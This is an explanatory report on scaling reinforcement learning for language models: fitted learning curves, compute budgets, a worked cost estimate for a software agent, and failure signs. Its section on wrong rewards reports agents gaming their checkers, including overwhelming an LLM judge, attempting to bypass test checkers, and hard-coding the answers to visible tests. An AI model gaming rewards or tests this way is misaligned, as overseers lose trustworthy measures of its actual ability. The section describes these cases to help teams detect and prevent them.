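On a curve with R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate is about 0.46 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.58 after 16,000 and 0.60 after 100,000. The first 16,000 hours bring 89% of the total gain, and the next 84,000 bring only 9%. The curve that Khatri and colleagues measured for their standard setup has the same ceiling but is steeper, with B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. It reaches 90% of its gain after about 8,000 hours, compared with 18,000 for the first curve.

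Khatri and colleagues combined the best training choices they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. In their largest run, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates, which would take 52 days on 80 chips. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours had a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rates in the second half of the run stayed close to the curve.

### What raises the ceiling

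Some choices, such as numerical precision, changed the ceiling itself. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model round numbers slightly differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. The size of each update depends on the ratio of those two probabilities. When the researchers calculated the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the ceiling of their baseline recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

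The loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also affected the ceiling. The DAPO loss drops a token from the update once its probability has moved too far in the rewarded direction, whereas the CISPO loss keeps every token and only caps its weight. Replacing DAPO with either CISPO or a third loss, GSPO, raised the ceiling considerably. Changing how the loss is averaged over tokens, rescaling the advantages or penalising long responses mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling.

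A fix that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little to a strong one. Khatri and colleagues also started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings of all the versions were within about 0.02 of each other, no more than the variation between identical runs. Going back to DAPO, for example, only reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. However, the 32-bit calculation still helped when the researchers trained a larger model.

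Longer responses, larger batches and larger models raised the ceiling even with the full recipe. The last column follows from the fitted values:

| Setup | Ceiling A | C_mid | B | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 8,000 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 36,000 |
| 2,048 responses per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 40,000 |
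| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 16,000 |

A setup with a higher ceiling can score lower for a long time. If the standard run and the large-batch run both start at 0.30, the large-batch run overtakes the standard run only at about 38,000 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard run leads 0.60 to 0.53, so a team that compared them then would choose the wrong setup for a 100,000-hour run.

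### How much stale data costs

Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of generating new responses while the model is still learning from old ones. In the batch method, the model generates enough responses for eight updates, then makes all eight updates in a row, so the last update uses responses from a policy seven updates old. In the streaming method, which ScaleRL uses, the generating chips receive new parameters after every update.

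The two methods reached similar ceilings, but the streaming method got there with less computation, partly because fewer chips were idle. It worked equally well whether the trainers could get up to four or up to eight updates ahead. An appendix to the paper contradicts the main text by claiming that the choice of method also changes the ceiling. The longer experiments favour the main text, because ScaleRL still ended within the 0.02 margin when it used the batch method.

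These tests make it plausible that overlapping updates saves time on mathematics problems with little downside. They don't cover agents that use tools, whose old episodes may differ more from what the current policy would do.

### How an early fit can misjudge the ceiling

Suppose that the example curve, with its ceiling of 0.61, is the true one, and a team has results only up to 2,000 GPU-hours. A curve with A = 0.75, B = 0.86 and C_mid = 4,200 fits those results almost perfectly:

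| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.61 | Ceiling of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.362 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | 0.403 | 0.401 |
| 2,000 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| 4,000 | 0.507 | 0.520 |
| 16,000 | 0.576 | 0.642 |
| 100,000 | 0.604 | 0.722 |

With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, chance typically shifts a measured pass rate by up to 0.4 percentage points. The team therefore can't tell the two curves apart at 2,000 hours, even though they differ by 12 percentage points at 100,000 hours.

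The predicted ceiling also depends on the type of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, R = A − D/C^B, to their largest run. Fitted to the results from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, the power law gave an impossible ceiling of 1.0. Without the results before 5,000 hours, it gave 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, although the fitting procedure helped keep it stable by considering only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80.

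The successful forecast of the 100,000-hour run was also easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by the end. If it started at 0.30, the second half added less than two percentage points, which is within the variation between identical runs. The 16,000-hour forecasts began at 8,000 hours, when the standard run had made about 90% of its gain. These tests show that a stable run keeps flattening as expected, but they provide little evidence that anyone can predict the ceiling while the pass rate is still rising steeply.

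*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) mostly covers runs that end in that steep part. A ceiling can't be estimated reliably from such runs, so the paper fits a straight line to the pass rate against the logarithm of computation. It also finds that models trained on more text before reinforcement learning gain more from each tenfold increase in computation.

A straight line approximates the true curve well over a short range but has no ceiling. In the example, a line that touches the curve at 2,000 hours passes 0.61 at about 15,000 hours and reaches 0.76 at 100,000.

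Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line and the S-shaped curve on Qwen3-14B. They fitted both to the first 200 updates, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to update 350, almost doubling the computation. When the model trained only on mathematics, its later results followed the straight line more closely. When they added 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems, progress levelled off and the S-shaped curve matched the results better. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for programming and planning.

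Several S-shaped curves can fit the same data equally well. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks agents' progress as they spend more time in an environment. Its fits are too close to decide between the curves, so it chooses between them by assuming a mechanism. For a run that is still rising steeply, a forecaster can fit both a straight line and an S-shaped curve and treat the gap between the two forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

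### How model size changes learning speed

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of test problems that each model failed, L, and fitted

$$\log L=-k(N)\,\log X+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

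where X is either the computation or the number of training examples, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets a model's starting level and k(N) sets how fast it learns. If k is 0.1, ten times as many examples reduce the failure rate by 21%, for instance from 50% to about 40%.

Larger models had a higher k, so they learned more from each example, but the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. If N₀ were 8 billion, a model with 32 billion parameters would learn at 80% of the maximum rate and one with 72 billion at 90%. The larger model's k would be only an eighth higher, but it would need 2.25 times as much computation per token. This is consistent with the measured results. When both models used the same amount of computation, the 32-billion model was ahead at first because it could make more updates.

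A law fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the learning rate of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though these solved fewer problems than Qwen models of similar size.

The total amount of practice mattered more than the number of different problems. With that total fixed, training on each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance. With 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones.

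Tan and colleagues' formula implies that the failure rate falls towards zero with enough computation, whereas ScaleRL's standard run levels off with 39% of attempts still failing. Both curves can fit well over the range the researchers measured, so the formula is better suited to comparing models within that range than to predicting a final pass rate.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a fixed number of attempts can use them for more problems per update, more attempts at each problem, or more updates. With one million attempts and 32 problems per update, 8 attempts per problem allow about 3,900 updates, while 512 allow only 61.

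In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how many attempts a model should make at each problem for a given compute budget. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then stopped rising. Models improved quickly with few attempts per problem but levelled off early, while with many attempts they improved slowly at first but for longer.

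On problems that the untrained model solved 30–60% of the time, using up to 512 attempts per problem was worthwhile, but raising the number to 2,048 gave no further improvement. On problems it solved at most 6.25% of the time, the best number was lower, even though hard problems need more attempts to produce a success. The researchers' explanation is that most of the extra attempts go to problems the model still can't solve, while fewer attempts per problem leave room for more updates on problems within its reach.

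The best number of attempts per problem also depends on the goal. More attempts help the model solve hard problems at least once in four tries and easy problems in all four. Learning one problem can also make the model worse at another, and more attempts spread progress more evenly. Among the problems the model could already sometimes solve, it stopped solving a larger share when it had only 8 attempts at each.

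Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference when they varied the number of attempts per problem and kept the total attempts per update fixed. But they tested only 8 to 32 attempts per problem, a narrow part of the range in *IsoCompute Playbook*. In that paper, at least on easy problems, changing the number of problems per update moved the validation score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts per problem.

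Calculating the reward may also take computation. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided a fixed computation budget between generating attempts, updating the model and calculating rewards. They trained small LoRA additions to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When automatic rules determined the reward, the 3-billion-parameter model often earned the most reward with about 72% of the computation going to updates. When a second model judged the reasoning, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the judge used some of the budget.

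The best split again depended on the test. Accuracy on two mathematics tests was usually highest with the most updates, whereas a judge of reasoning quality rated an intermediate number highest. The best accuracies for the five kinds of reward ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4%. With 500 test questions, chance shifts such a figure by about two points, so the experiment doesn't show which reward is best. Small pilot runs showed whether a setup needed many updates or fewer, but using them didn't improve on the best baseline in new runs.

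### Ord's case for weak returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares reinforcement learning with inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer questions. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, it published two charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

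Ord concludes that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase, it would take about 4,000 times as much. A later chart shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,000 times as much. By any of these figures, reinforcement learning needs nearly twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain.

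Comparing finished models gives a similar ratio. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's accuracy with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it used for GPT-5.

Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times as much pretraining. He cites two estimates that 100 times as much training gives about the same improvement as 1,000 times as much inference. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, he estimates that it would have to increase by a factor of 1,000,000.

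Ord's argument about computation doesn't depend on that factor. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total computation for training by only 9%. Once the two are equal, increasing it tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further growth in reinforcement learning required large increases in total computation.

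### How well the case holds up

Ord links these weak returns to his earlier argument that rewards carry very little information. A reader of the essay objected that a constant inefficiency shifts the curve without changing its slope. Ord accepted this but pointed out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during training. If response length grew in proportion to the number of episodes, the slope would halve.

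The objection weakens Ord's explanation but doesn't change the slopes on OpenAI's charts. Ord's estimate implies that reinforcement learning needs three times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, so matching 100 times as much pretraining would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The reader guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, which lowers that factor to between 1,000 and 10,000. Ord's figure is therefore too sensitive to this ratio to use in a forecast.

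ScaleRL gives another reason not to treat one slope as a general law. The steepest slope of its curve is proportional to both B and the total gain. The standard run, which starts from 0.30, gains about 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint and almost nothing near its ceiling. OpenAI's charts show about 16 points, but on a different test, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Within ScaleRL's own experiments, B ranged from 1.09 for programming to 2.44 for one mathematics setup. A difference in recipe or task can therefore matter as much as the difference Ord found between reinforcement learning and inference.

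For a fixed model and setup, ScaleRL predicts less long-run progress than Ord's straight line, because extra computation eventually brings no gain. Companies can raise the performance ceiling with larger models, longer responses and larger batches, but all three cost more. Ord emphasises that longer responses also make every later use of the model more expensive.

Later results don't settle the question. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite an April 2026 report from Meta in which the training scores of its Muse Spark model kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. Models also kept improving quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to September 2026 show. That makes a general slowdown after 2025 look unlikely, but it doesn't refute Ord's claim about reinforcement learning alone. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

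### What the fitted curves leave out

Most of these experiments use mathematics, with some programming. Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn agents to future work. Their validation problems come from the same collection as the training problems, which makes progress smoother and easier to predict. In their runs with small batches, the pass rate on those validation problems kept rising after progress on outside tests had stalled.

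Progress may not carry over to other subjects either. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely improved models' performance in programming and science, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and one improved while the other got worse on many tests in other subjects. A forecast for a new subject therefore needs test results from that subject.

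The curves also apply only to runs that remain stable. Khatri and colleagues' baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after 6,000. Instability usually began once 10–15% of responses hit the length limit, so that share is worth monitoring alongside the pass rate.

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of what its pretraining had used. The public figures for o3 and Grok 4 are only ratios, with each model getting roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor. OpenAI's o1 charts omit absolute amounts of computation, so an outsider can work out how much accuracy rose with a tenfold increase in computation but not how much computation that took.

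## A complete estimate for one agent, and how such estimates fail

Suppose a language-model agent solves 2% of software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and a team wants to raise its pass rate to 80% with reinforcement learning. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its finished program passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The team wants to know how much computation and how many days the training will take.

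### A first estimate

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 500 | A guess |
| Episodes per update | 768 | 48 tasks with 16 attempts each, as Khatri and colleagues used for mathematics |
| Tokens per episode | 1 million | A guess |
| Time per episode | 4 hours | A guess |
| Parameters used per token | 30 billion | The team's choice of model |
| Operations per second on one chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ |

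These values give 384,000 episodes and 3.8 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 8 operations per parameter for each token, which covers both generation and training, the total is

$$3.84\times10^{11}\times 8\times 3\times10^{10}\;\approx\;9.2\times10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

At the assumed speed, this takes about 64,000 GPU-hours. If every update waits for its episodes to finish, 500 updates take at least 2,000 hours, or 83 days. Thirty-two GPUs could do all the computation in that time. A team with 1,000 GPUs would still need 83 days, because it would still have to wait for the episodes to finish.

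At a pass rate of 2%, each batch contains about 15 successes, and about 13 of the 48 tasks have at least one. That is enough for the agent to start learning if the tasks are about equally hard. If the agent always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the others, all 16 attempts at each task get the same reward and the agent learns nothing.

### Replacing guesses with measurements

The closest published match is *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models to build whole software repositories from written specifications. Each update used 512 episodes, 16 for each of 32 tasks. With the larger model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, an episode took about 700,000 tokens, and on 61% of tasks the longest attempt lasted at least four hours. The guesses of a million tokens and four hours are therefore realistic.

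But the 83-day minimum assumes that four hours is the time limit for an episode, not the average length. With the smaller Qwen model, which has 122 billion parameters, the average episode lasted 1.93 hours, while the longest of 16 attempts at a task lasted 2.96 hours on average. If four hours were the average in the worked case, the same ratio of longest to average would make the wait at least 6.1 hours per update and raise the minimum to 128 days.

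An estimate can also be several times too high if it treats repeated text as new. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, but the models wrote only about 0.5% of them. Most of the rest was earlier text that the agent's software sent again with every request. A server that keeps its calculations for earlier text in memory doesn't have to repeat them. The worked case would need about 480,000 GPU-hours instead of 64,000 if the server had to process all 27.2 million tokens afresh in every episode.

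The assumed chip speed is too optimistic for generation. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model in which collecting episodes took 81.8% of the running time, even though collection had four times as many GPUs as training. Collection therefore used about 18 times as many GPU-hours as training. At that ratio, the worked case needs about 910,000 GPU-hours.

Data from the smaller Qwen model, which completed 12 updates in 16.1 hours on 32 nodes, suggests a lower figure. Assuming eight GPUs per node, which is common, it used 0.67 GPU-hours per episode, or about 260,000 GPU-hours for 384,000 episodes. Even the higher figure of 910,000 GPU-hours would occupy only about 460 chips for 83 days, so a team with more chips than that still has to wait for the episodes to finish.

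The number of updates is the least certain assumption. The larger Qwen model improved from 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 updates, which raised its odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a factor of 1.28. Going from 2% to 80% requires a 196-fold increase in the odds. If the odds kept rising by a factor of 1.28 every 48 updates, this would take about 1,000 updates, twice the guess. That is a long extrapolation from one short run with a different model. It also assumes that progress doesn't level off below 80%, as it did at 61% in ScaleRL's standard run on mathematics.

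### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change to the first estimate | GPU-hours | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64,000 | 83 days |
| Starting pass rate of 0.01% | 10 million | 36 years |
| Ten-hour episodes | 64,000–160,000 | 208 days |
| 1,000 updates | 128,000 | 167 days |
| Generation as slow as in *PEARL* | 910,000 | 83 days |
| Eight updates in progress at once | 64,000 | 10 days |
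| Four stages, each with its own check | 16,000 | 21 days |

The **starting pass rate** is the assumption that changes the answer most. At 0.01%, the agent succeeds once in 13 updates on average, or about once every two days. The figures in the table come from the one-number policy used for the maze. With that policy, learning takes about 160 times as many episodes from a pass rate of 0.01% as from 2%, close to the 200-fold difference expected from the 1/p rule. A real agent would probably do better, because it could learn from easier tasks first.

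Lengthening episodes to ten hours makes the run 2.5 times as long. The computation stays the same if the agent spends the extra time waiting for programs to run, and rises to 160,000 GPU-hours if it keeps writing at the same rate.

Overlapping the updates removes most of the delay, but the team then needs enough chips to keep up. At the smaller Qwen model's rate of 0.67 GPU-hours per episode, finishing in ten days takes about 1,000 chips. Stale data increases the compute needed. The training system in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) discards any episode that falls too many updates behind, so the agent can work on a task for hours and learn nothing from it.

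Wang and colleagues also show that the benefit depends on how the chips divide the work. For the larger model, 48 updates took 135 hours with separate chips for generation and training, because the training chips were often idle. The same updates took 91 hours when all the chips switched between the two jobs together, and 75 hours when small groups of chips switched independently. All three methods reached similar training scores. At the fastest rate, 500 updates would take 33 days.

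**Intermediate checks.** Suppose the task divides into four equally hard one-hour stages, and the agent can start an episode from any of them. The table assumes that 500 updates are still enough. A pass rate of 2% on the whole task corresponds to 38% on each stage, and the agent needs about 95% on each to reach 80% overall. Checks help even more when the agent starts with a 0.01% pass rate on the whole task. Its pass rate on each stage is then 10%, so it would get about 77 successes per batch instead of one every 13 batches.

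Intermediate rewards may also keep episodes shorter. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), episodes grew longer during training under every reward scheme, but they grew most when the agent was rewarded only for the final outcome. Episodes don't always grow, though. In *FC-SWE* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of solved tasks from 27.9% to 38.9% while tokens per attempt fell from 2.36 million to 1.96 million.

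A better estimate for the worked case uses about 1,000 updates, the measured GPU-hours per episode, and the measured time per overlapped update. The total is roughly 500,000 GPU-hours over roughly two months. That is eight times the GPU-hours of the first estimate, but slightly less time, because overlap saves more time than the extra updates add. The estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

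### The same estimate for a game agent

For an agent that learns a simple video game from scratch, the estimate depends mainly on how many interactions it needs and how fast the simulator runs. Suppose random play succeeds once in a million episodes of 1,000 frames. With a simulator that produces 300,000 frames a second, the agent reaches its first success in about an hour, on average. At the same pass rate, the software agent would need about 1,300 batches, or 217 days. The game agent can start from a far lower pass rate because each failure takes so little time.

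### Signs that training is failing

| Failure | What the team sees | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in the batch | Every reward is zero and the policy doesn't change | Easier tasks, intermediate checks or worked solutions |
| Learning that doesn't carry over | Reward rises on training tasks but not on held-out tasks | More varied tasks and fewer repetitions |
| Early plateau | The pass rate levels off far below the target | Longer time limits, larger batches or a larger model |
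| Loss of variety | Attempts at a task become nearly identical, and pass@16 falls while pass@1 rises | An earlier version of the policy and smaller changes per update |
| Exploitation of a flawed checker | Reward rises, but a stricter check shows no improvement | A repaired checker and a policy from before the exploit |

If a batch of 768 episodes contains no successes, the team should conclude that the starting pass rate is much lower than 2% or that the checker is broken. At a true pass rate of 2%, the chance of such a batch is about one in five million.

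A plateau takes longer to recognise. When the pass rate is near 50%, chance typically shifts a single batch's result by about two percentage points, while the larger Qwen model gained only 0.13 points per update. A flat stretch of ten updates is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped improving.

Crashes can look like a lack of ability. Desai and colleagues examined a sample of 746 failed attempts and found that 141 failed before the agent had done anything, because the test software or environment crashed. A training program that gives such attempts a reward of zero penalises the agent for faults it didn't cause. Wang and colleagues mostly exclude attempts that they can't score. When an attempt runs out of time, they score the unfinished work, so the agent can still get credit for partial progress.

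### When the reward is wrong

Exploiting a flawed checker is the most misleading failure, because the learning curve looks like success. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, describes a case where the checker used a language model to judge part of each answer. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept answers it should have rejected. A curve based on those rewards would have made the agent appear to be getting better at search. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the answers.

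*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges of different quality on medical and science questions. One judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time and the other 92%. With the weaker judge, the training reward diverged from the panel's scores, and the policy's performance peaked at step 200. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training.

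A low starting pass rate makes a flawed checker more dangerous. Desai and colleagues found that agents submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checker in 10.2% of 1,300 runs, with rates from zero to 26% depending on the model. None of the attempts they identified earned a reward. But if the agent in the worked case tried this in 10.2% of its episodes and the checker missed one attempt in five, half of its first successes would be false, and training would reinforce cheating as much as programming.

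An agent's pass rate on visible tests can also overstate what it can do, even when it doesn't deliberately cheat. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave finished agents visible tests for individual features and kept back tests that combined those features. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. On programs of more than 25,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 100 percentage points. One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it probably comes from agents trying and failing to make the parts work together.

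Teams can make checkers harder to exploit. The checker in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds the program from its source code, prevents the agent's code from reading the expected answers or writing the reward, and changes the inputs of public tests so that memorised answers fail. The researchers also attacked the checker during development. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a model on rewards from deliberately weakened checkers and scores every attempt with an exact checker, so any false gain shows up at each step. When an exact check is impractical to run on every episode, a team can still run a stricter check on a random sample from each batch.

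### Questions for judging an estimate

- How many attempts is the starting pass rate based on? Two successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which could change the number of episodes needed by a factor of 30.
- How do successes vary between tasks?
- Which measured learning curve supports the number of updates, and did that run start and end near the same pass rates?
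- Does the token count include text that the agent's software sends again with each request?
- Do the GPU-hours come from a real run or only from a count of operations?
- Is the episode time an average or a limit, and how many updates can overlap?
- Could the agent get the reward without doing the task, and has anyone tried?
- Will the team measure the final pass rate on new tasks, with a checker that the agent never trained against?
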